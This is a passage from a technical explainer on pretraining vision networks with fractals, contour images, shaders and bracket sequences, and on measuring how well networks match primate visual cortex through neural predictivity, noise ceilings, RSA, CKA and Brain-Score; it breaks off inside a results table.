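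The published results also use different measures for different tasks, so part of the 0.834 reflects which tasks have higher numbers. After rescaling the scores and results within each family, the combined score reached 0.586, only slightly above the 0.556 of DINOv2 similarity alone. The rescaled comparison is more relevant to someone choosing between several renderings for one task. Fitting the combined score also requires known training results, and the researchers still recommend a final test on real images. SynGallery illustrates why that test is needed, because its renders were no closer to the visitors' photographs in DINOv3's features than the catalogue photographs were, yet the network trained on the renders performed better.

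## How much can a network learn from abstract patterns?

*SimpleProc* trained depth networks on meaningless shapes placed in a 3D scene in front of cameras. Fractals, noise and other abstract patterns show no scene, so they are a stricter test of whether a network can learn to see without photographs.

### How FractalDB draws and labels its images

FractalDB's iterated function systems are easiest to follow in a small example. This one has three rules, each of which halves both coordinates and then shifts the point:

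- Rule 1: (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.5y)
- Rule 2: (x, y) → (0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y)
- Rule 3: (x, y) → (0.5x + 0.25, 0.5y + 0.5)

Suppose the point starts at (0, 0) and chance picks rules 2, 3, 1, 3 and 2.

| Step | Rule | New point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 4 | 3 | (0.375, 0.625) |
| 5 | 2 | (0.6875, 0.3125) |

All the points lie in a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Rule 1 puts the next point in the lower left part, rule 2 in the lower right and rule 3 at the top. No rule puts a point in the middle, which leaves a triangular hole. Each part is a half-size copy of the whole, so it has a hole too, and so do its own parts. After thousands of steps, the points form a triangle with holes of many sizes.

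According to *Pre-training without Natural Images*, the program that generates FractalDB creates each category by choosing two to eight rules at random, with each of the numbers a to f between −1 and 1. It then rejects systems whose marks fill too little of the picture. The example has three rules of six numbers each, and those 18 numbers define its category. Every picture drawn from them gets the same label, so nobody has to look at the pictures to label them.

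The program varies the pictures within a category by multiplying one of the numbers by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8, rotating the fractal, or drawing it with different small patches instead of single dots. Labels based on the rules worked better than labels based on appearance. A network pretrained with the rule-based labels reached 77.3% accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 57.0% when a program grouped the fractals by how similar they looked.

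### Fine-tuning after training on fractals and outlines

The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on several datasets. Pascal VOC contains photographs of everyday objects, and Omniglot contains handwritten characters.

| First trained on | CIFAR-100 | Pascal VOC | Omniglot | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.7% | 58.9% | 1.1% | 49.9% | 76.1% |
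| FractalDB, 1,000 categories | 75.7% | 58.9% | 20.9% | 49.5% | 70.3% |
| FractalDB, 10,000 categories | 77.3% | 73.6% | 29.2% | 50.8% | 71.5% |
| Places365 photographs | 76.9% | 78.6% | 10.5% | – | 71.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 84.6% | 85.8% | 17.5% | 50.3% | – |

Training first on fractals helped a great deal on the small datasets, and on Omniglot it worked better than training first on photographs. On CIFAR-100 and Pascal VOC, ImageNet photographs were clearly better, probably because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object. On the two large datasets, fractals either barely helped or made results worse. A network first trained on Places365 photographs also did worse on ImageNet than one that started from random weights, so the loss is not specific to fractals.

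Later work asked which property of the fractals mattered. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) trained ViTs on FractalDB, and those networks gave most weight to the fractals' outlines. *Replacing Labeled Real-image Datasets with Auto-generated Contours* (2022) then showed that images made only of outlines could match fractals. Takashima, Hayamizu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Atoms*, explored outlines more systematically. Their program starts with an ellipse and moves each point on it towards or away from the centre. At angle θ, it multiplies the distance from the centre by

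1 + λ₁ sin(n₁θ) + λ₂ sin(n₂θ) + a little noise

With λ₁ = 0.5, n₁ = 5 and n₂ = 0, this factor swings between 0.5 and 1.5 five times around the ellipse, which gives a starfish shape. Each image contains up to 200 such outlines, one inside another. Images in the same class share the numbers that fix the shapes but differ in the position and brightness of the lines. Takashima and colleagues found that the variety of outlines was crucial. After training on 21 million of these images and fine-tuning on ImageNet, a ViT-B reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 84.2% after training on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million photographs.

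*Scaling Backwards* compares several of these datasets, also with a ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| First trained on | Number of images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-21k photographs | 14 million | 81.8% |
| FractalDB | 21 million | 81.8% |
| Outlines of polygons | 21 million | 82.4% |
| Visual Atoms | 21 million | 82.7% |
| One fractal with small changes | 1 | 82.1% |

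The last row shows the study's own method, which takes one fractal and adds a small random amount, at most 0.05, to each number in its rules. In the triangle example, the top part would move or stretch by a few hundredths of the triangle's width. Each changed version is its own class, and the network must tell the versions apart, although most look the same to a person. The ViT-B saw 21,000 versions, so "one image" understates how many images it trained on.

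The size of the changes matters. In tests with a small ViT-T, changes of at most 0.05 gave 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Changes of at most 0.005 gave 19.9%, far below the 64.2% of a network trained from scratch. The content of the image also matters, since the same method applied to plain Gaussian noise gave 1.1%.

These results show that abstract images can be as good a starting point as millions of photographs. They are weaker evidence of what the network learned from the abstract images, because training on ImageNet's photographs alone already gives 79.8% and the whole table spans less than 3 points. Fine-tuning settings can matter about as much, since Visual Atoms scored 83.7% in its own paper and 82.7% here.

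### Which image statistics help?

For each image source, Baradad and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with contrastive learning on about 105,000 images. They then tested the networks by linear probing instead of fine-tuning. The table gives the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-100.

| Training images | How they are made | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | – | 21% |
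| Fractals | FractalDB's rules | 33% |
| Statistical noise | Random noise adjusted to share statistics with photographs | 31–40% |
| Feature visualisations | Noise adjusted until it strongly activates chosen units of a network | 35–39% |
| Dead leaves | Simple shapes dropped until they cover the canvas | 35–41% |
| Game scenes | Minecraft | 41% |
| Untrained generators | StyleGAN, an image generator, with random weights | 34–43% |
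| Places365 photographs | – | 55% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 60% |

The statistical noise gives the clearest evidence of which statistics help, because the researchers added them one at a time. Noise with a power spectrum like that of photographs gave 31%. Limiting each image to a few main colours in unequal amounts raised this to 37%, and adding wavelet statistics raised it to 40%. A wavelet is a small filter that responds to edges of one size and direction. In photographs, most of its responses are close to zero and a few are very large, because most surfaces are smooth and edges are rare.

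The results for untrained generators were similar. StyleGAN with its usual random weights gave 34% accuracy. When the researchers built its filters from wavelets and added noise with a natural spectrum, accuracy rose to 42%. Using the same wavelet across a layer's outputs, which produces visible lines and edges, gave 43%. The generator was not trained on photographs, but these changes built knowledge about photographs into its design.

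The researchers also measured how well various properties of a dataset predicted accuracy on ImageNet-100.

| Property of the dataset | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall distance from real images in a feature space | −0.85 |
| Recall, the share of real images that the dataset covers | 0.83 |
| Precision, the share of its images that resemble real ones | −0.67 |
| Difference in colours from real images | −0.57 |
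| Slope of the power spectrum | Weak |

Precision correlated negatively with accuracy because datasets with realistic images, such as simple rendered scenes, tended to cover only a small part of what photographs show. At equal recall, the correlation was weakly positive (0.22), so the negative correlation does not mean that realism does harm. Coverage mattered more than realism, as it did for generated images. The power spectrum probably mattered little in this comparison because most of the datasets already had a natural one.

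Contrastive learning also requires two crops of one image to look similar enough for the network to match them, but not so similar that matching is trivial. Accuracy was highest when the crops differed by an intermediate amount.

### Twenty-one thousand small programs

Designing each kind of noise took expert knowledge, and drawing more images from one design soon helped little. For the best untrained generator, an endless supply of new images raised accuracy on the full ImageNet only from 38.1% to 38.9%. In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead increased the number of designs, collecting about 21,000 shaders from Twitter and from Shadertoy, a website where programmers share them. A shader is a short program that computes the colour of every pixel. Each one draws a moving pattern, so different moments give different images.

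Training directly on these images worked poorly. The network could tell most shaders apart by simple features such as the background colour, so training did little to make it learn anything else. Averaging six images from different shaders, with random weights, removed many of these shortcuts. The table compares the results with those from earlier datasets. Each network is a ResNet-50 trained with contrastive learning on 1.3 million images (5.2 million for the mixture of noise datasets).

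| Training images | Linear probing on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| FractalDB | 23.9% |
| Shaders | 30.3% |
| Noise with natural spectrum, colours and wavelets | 35.3% |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 38.1% |
| Mixture of four noise datasets | 40.1% |
| Shaders, averaged | 44.8% |
| Places365 photographs | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

The averaged shaders closed 38% of the gap between the best single noise dataset and Places365. FractalDB is 32 points behind Places365 in this comparison, although its fine-tuning results rivalled those of photographs. FractalDB was designed for training with labels, but in a smaller test on ImageNet-100, a network trained to name the fractal categories reached 26.5%, against 33.1% with contrastive learning.

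With the total number of images fixed at 100,000, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of shaders and was still rising at 21,000 shaders. If this trend continued, each doubling would add about the same number of percentage points, so matching the accuracy of training on photographs by adding shaders would take many more of them.

The gap was smaller on other downstream tasks. Across a group of benchmark tasks with ordinary photographs, averaged shaders reached 57.2% and Places365 reached 59.7%. On specialised images, such as medical scans and aerial pictures, both reached about 84%, but an untrained network already reached 54% on these.

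### Separating knowledge from perception

A linear classifier stores its knowledge of photographs in weights, which are hard to edit because every training photograph influences them. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) proposed keeping this knowledge in a database instead. To classify a photograph, the program computes its features, finds the most similar stored photographs and returns their most common label. If three of the five closest are zebras, the answer is "zebra". Deleting a stored photograph removes it from the classifier completely.

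However, if the network that computes the features was trained on photographs, its weights retain information from them. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, therefore trained that network only on shader images. They use "perception" to mean the ability to compute useful features, which is stored in the network's weights, and "knowledge" to mean facts about the real world, such as what a zebra looks like, which are stored only in the database.

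They also improved the training images. Their program picks three shader images, divides the first into regions of similar colour, and uses those regions as a stencil to combine the other two. Averaging the resulting images, as in the earlier work, gave the best classification results. The next table shows the accuracy of a small ViT using the database, with no further training.

| Network trained on | Flowers | Birds | Food | ImageNet |
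|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Combined shaders | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| Places365 photographs | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% | 68.9% |

The shader-trained network beat the Places365 network on flowers, birds and food. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that Places365 taught its network to connect things that occur together in scenes, which does not help to tell one flower from another. On ImageNet, the shader-trained network was 9 points behind the Places365 network and 31 points behind the network trained on ImageNet. Part of the 31-point gap exists because the ImageNet network was trained on the same classes used in the test. The best procedural features are still of limited use for birds, scoring 27.1% against 55.2% for the ImageNet network.

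The split makes the influence of a single photograph easy to measure, because only 0.6% of the ImageNet photographs in the database changed any test answer when removed. It also saves computing time, since computing the features for the database took 1.5 GPU-hours, while training a linear classifier took 4 GPU-days.

### Adding the look of a few thousand photographs

Most abstract images have unnatural colours and textures. In *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training*, Salehi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with about 7,000 licence-free photographs, far fewer than ImageNet contains.

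Salehi and colleagues first built a new kind of fractal, based on the Mandelbrot set. To draw the Mandelbrot set, a program takes each point c of the picture, starts at z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. For c = −1 the values are 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, which stay small, so the point belongs to the set. For c = 1 they are 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, which grow without limit, so the point is outside it. Salehi and colleagues replaced z² with a small neural network that has random weights. Each new set of weights gives a new fractal, and the colours depend on how quickly the values grow.

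Then they used style transfer, which normally makes a photograph look like a painting, to give each fractal the colours and textures of a randomly chosen photograph. They trained a small ViT without labels on 100,000 images of each kind and tested it by linear probing on ImageNet-100.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Visual Atoms | 38.9% |
| The 7,000 photographs alone | 44.8% |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 48.1% |
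| New fractals | 48.5% |
| New fractals in the style of the photographs | 59.2% |
| ImageNet-100 photographs | 78.2% |

The styled fractals scored more than 10 points higher than either the fractals or the photographs alone. A few photographs can therefore supply statistics that are hard to program, while the fractals supply variety. Style transfer also improved the other synthetic datasets tested. However, the styled images are no longer purely procedural, and they still leave a gap of 19 points. Visual Atoms, one of the best datasets for fine-tuning, came last here, but its images were designed for training with labels.

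### Warming up on brackets

Shinnick and colleagues went further and used no images at all. They trained a ViT on sequences of brackets, such as ( [ ] < > ), using 64 kinds of bracket. They hid half of the closing brackets, and the network had to fill them in. To restore the last bracket in the example, it has to keep track of the first one across the brackets in between. The sequences skip the layer that turns image patches into vectors. Each symbol gets a fixed random vector instead, so the learning has to happen in the remaining layers.

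This warm-up used 3.8 million sequences, 1% of the number of image examples used in the normal ImageNet training that followed. The table shows how a ViT-B/16 performed after that training from four different starting points.

| Starting point | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 77.49% |
| Warm-up on the same number of FractalDB images | 78.06% |
| Weights set by a formula to resemble trained ones | 78.68% |
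| Warm-up on brackets | 79.21% |

Bracket warm-up raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 68.5% to 72.0%. The gain came from the structure of the sequences, since shuffling the symbols within each one lowered accuracy to 67.2%. Sequences that repeat their first half gave 66.4%, so the ability to track nested dependencies may be useful for images too. However, a formula that needs no training data achieved about two thirds of the gain on ImageNet, so much of the benefit may come from better-arranged starting weights.

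The warm-up complements training on photographs but cannot replace it. When it ends, the network has not yet processed an image, and its image-patch layer is still untrained. With the warm-up, the network needed 28% fewer image examples to match the usual accuracy, but it still needed more than 270 million, counting repeated use of the same photographs.

### Which features do abstract patterns teach?

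A network trained on abstract patterns learns mainly local features, such as edges, outlines, colour contrasts and textures. It does not learn which different-looking parts belong to one object, or which objects belong to one category.

To compare a network's layers, *Pre-training without Natural Images* froze more and more layers of a ResNet-50 trained on FractalDB, starting with those nearest the image, and fine-tuned the rest on CIFAR-100.

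| Frozen part of the network | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7% |
| First of five stages | 72.2% |
| First two | 72.0% |
| First three | 68.0% |
| First four | 56.2% |
| All five | 24.7% |

With three stages frozen, the network still did better than one trained from scratch, which reached 62.7%, but with four frozen it did worse. Fractals had thus produced useful early features but poor late ones. *Scaling Backwards* found the same division in a ViT. In linear probing of its first three layers, training on a single fractal beat training on ImageNet, but the study reports no such lead for deeper layers. With bracket sequences, by contrast, almost all of the benefit on CIFAR-100 came from the last four of the network's twelve layers. Shinnick and colleagues cannot yet explain why.

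Features learned from abstract patterns can also be used to judge how similar images are overall. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared networks with people who had chosen which of two images was more like a third, judging by layout, pose and content as well as colour. Their best shader-trained network agreed with people 82.4% of the time, less than 1 percentage point below the Places365 network. Its features also separated objects such as a bicycle or a zebra from the background.

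The same network, however, gave the hub and spokes of the bicycle's wheel different features, while the photograph-trained networks gave them similar ones. This is because training rewards a network for giving similar features to a small crop and a larger view of the same image. Hubs and spokes often appear together in photographs, so a network trained on photographs learns to connect them even though they look different. The shader images contain no wheels, so a network trained on them does not learn this connection.

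The shader-trained network can give separate features to parts of the same object, which leads to wrong answers in the database search. In a photograph of a weighing scale, it gave separate features to the metal body, the dial and the hand, and the closest match in the database had similar-looking regions but belonged to another class. Classifying every part of an image with a large database was harder still, because a part of one object often resembled a part of something else.

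Photographs do not seem to teach networks grouping as a general skill either. The researchers also showed the networks simple drawings in which people automatically group elements, for example because they lie close together or form a line. With few exceptions, neither the shader-trained nor the photograph-trained networks grouped the elements as people do. Photographs probably add experience of which parts go together in particular objects.

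## How is a network's match to brain activity measured?

Researchers show the same images to a network and to an animal or a person, then compare the network's representations with the recorded brain activity. They need this comparison because accuracy on photographs shows whether a network's features are useful, but not whether a primate brain uses similar ones.

### The ventral stream

Signals from the eyes reach the back of the brain and pass through a chain of areas called the ventral stream: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge of one orientation in one small part of the visual field. V2 neurons respond to combinations of edges and to textures, and many V4 neurons respond to curved contours, simple shapes and colours. IT neurons respond to whole objects or large parts of them, such as faces.

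IT responses differ between objects but change little with an object's position, size, pose or background (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*). A linear classifier can therefore often read an object's category from these responses. IT also carries information about an object's position and pose, according to earlier work cited in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

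### Recordings from macaques and people

In macaques, researchers implant arrays of fine electrodes in the cortex. Each electrode picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of a site, meaning one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. Cadieu and colleagues showed each image for 100 milliseconds and counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. They averaged the counts over 47 showings because a neuron's response to the same image varies between showings. A newer macaque dataset, TVSD, covers 22,248 images and two animals, according to *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026).

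In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery and measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), the most widely used collection of this kind, has voxels 1.8 millimetres wide, so each one averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. A network can therefore predict a voxel well without matching any single neuron in it.

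### Neural predictivity

The most common measure asks how well a linear readout of the network's features predicts brain responses. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, set out a standard version:

1. Show the same images to the animal and the network, and average each site's responses over repeated showings.
2. Choose a layer of the network and record its features x₁, x₂, … for every image.
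3. On some of the images, fit a linear map from the features to the response of one site: p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.
4. Use the map to predict the site's responses to the held-out images.
5. Compute the correlation r between the predictions p and the measured responses y.
6. Do this for every site in the area and take the median, then average over several ways of splitting the images.

The correlation in step 5 is

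r = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² × Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² )

where i runs over the held-out images, and ȳ and p̄ are the averages.

A layer often has more features than there are images. An unrestricted linear map can then reproduce any set of training responses exactly, even random ones, so the map needs a restriction. Ridge regression keeps the map's weights w₁, w₂, … small by adding a penalty α(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the prediction error. Partial least squares first condenses the features into a few combinations that vary closely with the responses. Schrimpf and colleagues used 25 such combinations. Ridge regression is the default in BBScore, a newer testing toolkit, and *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) tries 21 values of α for each neuron or voxel.

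Here is one site with invented numbers. Suppose the layer has two features, and the fitted map is p = 20x₁ + 10x₂.

| Held-out image | x₁ | x₂ | Predicted spikes per second | Measured spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 50 | 40 |

Both averages are 30. The products of the deviations add up to 0 + 200 + 0 + 200 + 200 = 600, and each set of squared deviations adds up to 1,000, so r = 600/1,000 = 0.60.

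### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not reach r = 1, because it cannot predict the random part of a response. If σ² is the variance of the part that the image determines, ν² is the variance of the noise in a single showing, and n is the number of showings, the highest possible correlation is

ceiling = √( σ² / (σ² + ν²/n) )

When signal and noise are equally strong, the ceiling is 0.71 for one showing and 0.99 for 50.

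Researchers don't know σ² and ν² in advance, so they usually split the showings into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across images. Each half's average is noisier than the full average, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the correlation between the halves is h, the reliability of the full average is 2h/(1 + h), and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability. If h = 0.68 for the invented site, the reliability is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.90, and the corrected score is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67.

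Studies often leave out the square root and divide by the reliability itself, which would give 0.74 here. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite this as a known source of inflated scores. Schrimpf and colleagues don't mention a square root in describing their ceilings of 0.892 for V4 and 0.817 for IT. Taking the square root would raise these ceilings to about 0.94 and 0.90. The ranking of networks would hardly change, but all of them would be further from the ceiling.

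The square-root formula can also be inaccurate because it assumes that an image always produces the same underlying response. Responses can shift between recording sessions or as a picture becomes familiar. Maier and colleagues show mathematically and in simulations that the usual estimates of the ceiling are then too low, which makes corrected scores too high. Showing each image more times reduces the error. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected to the corrected score, which for the invented site would be 0.60 to 0.67. Schrimpf and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the ceiling may be too high for any single model to reach because each monkey's neurons have their own quirks. Two monkeys are too few to measure how much this matters.

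### Representational similarity analysis

Two other measures compare representations without fitting a map. The first, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares how far apart images are in each representation. In Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, 24 people viewed 62 images during fMRI. For each of the 1,891 possible pairs of images, the researchers computed the distance between the two patterns of activity in IT. They did the same with the features of a network layer and correlated the two lists of distances. For example, if two faces produce similar patterns in the brain and a chair produces a very different one, a network scores well when its features are also similar for the two faces and very different for the chair.

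Plain RSA fits no map from the network to the brain, so its result depends on how many features of each kind the network has. A network might contain the same edge detectors as V1 but have far too many for vertical edges, which would distort the distances between its representations of images. Storrs and colleagues also tested a version of RSA that reweights the features to fit the brain data, which improved the match to IT by 124%. Neural predictivity always allows such reweighting, so a network can do well on it and badly on plain RSA.

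### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how two systems arrange the same images. Put the features of one system in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and those of the other in a table Y with the same images. Subtract each column's average. Linear CKA, as defined by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

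CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where YᵀX holds the products of every column of Y with every column of X, summed over the images, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 for identical representations and 0 if no feature of one system is correlated with any feature of the other.

CKA stays the same when each feature's average is shifted, when all features are scaled by the same factor, or when the feature space is rotated, which includes reordering the features. It does change when single features are stretched. For example, if X has two uncorrelated features of equal strength and Y is a copy of X with the first feature tripled, then CKA = (9 + 1)/(√2 × √82) ≈ 0.78, although a linear map could turn one into the other perfectly.

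Kornblith and colleagues kept this sensitivity on purpose. They prove that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear change gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent features as there are images. Neural predictivity avoids this problem by restricting the map from network features to neural responses and testing it on held-out images.

CKA is symmetric, while neural predictivity measures only how well a network's features predict brain activity. Neural predictivity does not directly penalize a network for features that the brain lacks, because the map from network to brain can give them a weight near zero.

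Researchers mostly use CKA to compare networks with each other. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA matches corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, and that early layers, but not later ones, become similar even when the networks train on different datasets. Xie and colleagues use CKA to compare networks trained for different tasks on the same rendered images.

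### Brain-Score

Brain-Score is an online platform that runs such tests in a standard way. Each benchmark combines a dataset with a measure and a ceiling. The first version, from 2018, averaged three benchmarks: neural predictivity for 88 V4 sites, neural predictivity for 168 IT sites, and a test of behaviour. DenseNet-169, the best network at the time, scored 0.663, 0.606 and 0.378, for an overall score of 0.549. Among networks below 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate ones tended to score higher (r = 0.92), but above 70% there was no significant relation. The platform now covers dozens of datasets, including recordings from V1 and V2.

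Researchers can run only a limited set of public benchmarks on their own computers. The public benchmarks for V4 and IT use rendered objects on natural backgrounds. For the rest, researchers must submit a network through Brain-Score's website, so they cannot tune it to those recordings. Brain-Score tests the candidate layers on the public data, assigns the best one to each brain area, and then scores that layer on the private data, as its *Developer Clarifications* describe. A study that reports only public scores uses the same data to choose the layer and to score it, which probably raises every network's score a little.

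Scores from different years are not on the same scale. The 2018 figures are plain correlations, but in a sample output published with Brain-Score's code, a correlation of 0.225 with a ceiling of 0.816 becomes a score of 0.076, which is (0.225/0.816)². The software therefore divides the correlation by the ceiling and squares the result, so a score of 0.25 means the correlation is half the ceiling.

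The behavioural benchmark tests whether a network has difficulty with the same images as people do. In the original experiment, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it had contained. For the network, a classifier trained on the second-to-last layer's features estimates the probability of each object. If the image shows a dog and the alternative is a bear, the network's result is p(dog)/(p(dog) + p(bear)). Brain-Score converts both sets of results to a standard measure of how well the network or people told the two objects apart, subtracts the average for each pair of objects, and correlates the network's remaining values with people's across 240 images. A network that was always right would not get a perfect score, because people make mistakes on some images and not others.

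### The untrained baseline

A network with random weights also predicts brain activity to some extent. Its filters still respond to local contrast, its layers combine information over larger and larger areas, and the linear map can pick out whichever features are useful. The table shows the scores that Xie and colleagues report for ResNet-50 on Brain-Score's public benchmarks.

| Network | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
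|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.212 | 0.108 | 0.387 | 0.246 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.250 | 0.324 | 0.590 | 0.557 |

The photograph-trained network scores 0.25 in V1, but the untrained network reaches the same score in IT. Using the untrained network as a baseline also changes how close two trained networks appear. For example, a hypothetical network scoring 0.231 in V1 would reach 92% of the photograph-trained network's score, but only half of the improvement that training on photographs brings.

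Some studies found that untrained networks matched V1 better than trained ones. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traces one such result, from the same researcher's earlier work, to leaving each voxel's average response in the data used for RSA. The distance between two images then depends largely on how strongly each image activates V1 as a whole. On NSD, the untrained network led by 0.116 with the averages left in. Removing the differences in overall strength put it 0.009 behind, and with the dataset's standard normalisation none of 28 analyses favoured it. With ridge regression, the trained network was ahead in all eight people.

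Leutenegger also tested a simpler baseline, a coarse map of each image's brightness and contrast. With ridge regression, this map predicted V1 better than every network in two fMRI datasets. The networks were small and either untrained or trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so stronger ones might do better. Still, a network can score well in V1 simply because its features reflect contrast.

### Similar scores from different computations

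Networks can also reach the same score in different ways. Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks with 8 to 201 layers. After training on photographs and reweighting to fit the brain data, all nine matched human IT about equally well. They process images through quite different sequences of steps, so the score could not show which design was closer to the brain's.

A linear map can also succeed because two features happen to occur together in the images. Suppose an IT neuron responds to animal faces and a network has a feature for fur. Animal faces and fur usually appear together in photographs, so the feature predicts the neuron's response well. The test would show the difference only if it included images such as a shaved dog or a fur coat.

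Cadieu and colleagues found that networks could rival the inferior temporal cortex (IT) at separating object categories. They concluded that a shared mechanism was possible but not yet established. Schrimpf and colleagues likewise caution that Brain-Score can rank one network above another without showing why.

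## Do networks trained on rendered objects predict the visual cortex as well as photograph-trained ones?

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used rendered objects both to choose and to test a network that predicted the responses of IT neurons far better than earlier models had. Ten years later, Xie and colleagues compared networks trained only on rendered images with a photograph-trained network. The networks trained on rendered images predicted neural responses almost as well, but the gap depends on the brain area, the baseline and the pictures the monkeys saw.

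### An early model of IT, built with rendered objects

Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images. Each image showed a photorealistic 3D object from one of eight categories, such as faces, cars or fruits, in front of an unrelated natural scene. The objects varied widely in position, size and pose.

The researchers first tested thousands of small convolutional networks on these images. The design of each network was determined by 57 settings, including the number of layers (one to three) and the size of the area each unit covered. The filter weights were random, within limits also determined by the settings. For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could categorize the objects from the network's features, and how much of the variation in IT responses those features predicted.

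| How the researchers picked the networks | Number of networks | Correlation between accuracy and IT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,016 | 0.55 |
| By searching for accurate categorisation | 2,043 | 0.78 |
| By searching for good prediction of IT | 1,876 | 0.80 |

The best networks from the search for categorisation accuracy predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT, even though the accuracy search used no brain data. However, the networks selected for predicting IT were not the best at categorising.

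The researchers then searched among combinations of deeper networks, using a separate set of "screening" images. Like the test images, these showed objects on randomly selected backgrounds, but the objects, categories and backgrounds were all different. The search produced a four-layer network called HMO, which matched people's accuracy on the test images. The next table gives the share of the explainable variation in IT and V4 responses that each model predicted.

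| Model | IT | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed model of V1 | 16% | 11% |
| Hand-designed model of V2 | 26% | 34% |
| HMAX, an older model of the ventral stream | 25% | 24% |
| HMO, layer 1 | 4% | 8% |
| HMO, layer 2 | 21% | 48% |
| HMO, layer 3 | 36% | 52% |
| HMO, top layer | 48% | 33% |
| Perfect knowledge of each object's category | 15% | 8% |

The top layer predicted IT best and the layer below it predicted V4 best, which matches the order of the two areas in the brain. The last row shows a hypothetical observer that knows only the category labels. Its score of 15% means that IT neurons respond to much besides category, and position and pose are likely candidates.

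So rendered objects were enough to find a good model of IT. But the search chose network designs, including the average and spread of the filter weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a network learns when training adjusts every weight on rendered images. It also did not include a network trained on photographs.

Cadieu and colleagues compared HMO with two photograph-trained networks on 1,960 images of the same kind. Both separated the object categories more accurately than HMO. They also had more layers, and training had adjusted their weights on a million or more photographs, so the photographs did not necessarily cause their lead.

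### 1.3 million images of 548 objects

Xie and colleagues kept the design fixed and varied the training. They rendered a dataset, TDW-117, with ThreeDWorld, the simulation platform of Gan and colleagues. It has 1.3 million images of 548 object models in 117 categories, an average of about 2,400 images per model and between four and five models per category.

The researchers trained ResNet-50s on these images to estimate different properties of the object:

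- its category, out of 117,
- its identity, out of 548 models,
- its distance from the camera,
- its translation, meaning its position,
- its rotation.

The spatial latents are distance, translation and rotation. A network trained only on distance outputs a single number, so its task looks far simpler than classifying images into 117 categories.

The study's main question was whether categorisation is the only goal that makes a network resemble the ventral stream. Most leading models of the ventral stream had been trained on that task, which seemed to imply that evolution and experience shaped the ventral stream to categorise objects. The reference network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It was trained on about as many images as the rendered-image networks, but it learned 1,000 classes instead of 117, and almost every picture showed a different object. It therefore differs from those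 networks in object variety and training task, as well as in how its training images were made.

### Scores measured from the untrained baseline

The headline figure is the average of four neural predictivity scores from Brain-Score's public benchmarks, one each for V1, V2, V4 and IT.

| Network | Average neural score | Share of the ImageNet score | Share of the ImageNet gain over an untrained network |
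|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.238 | 55% | 0% |
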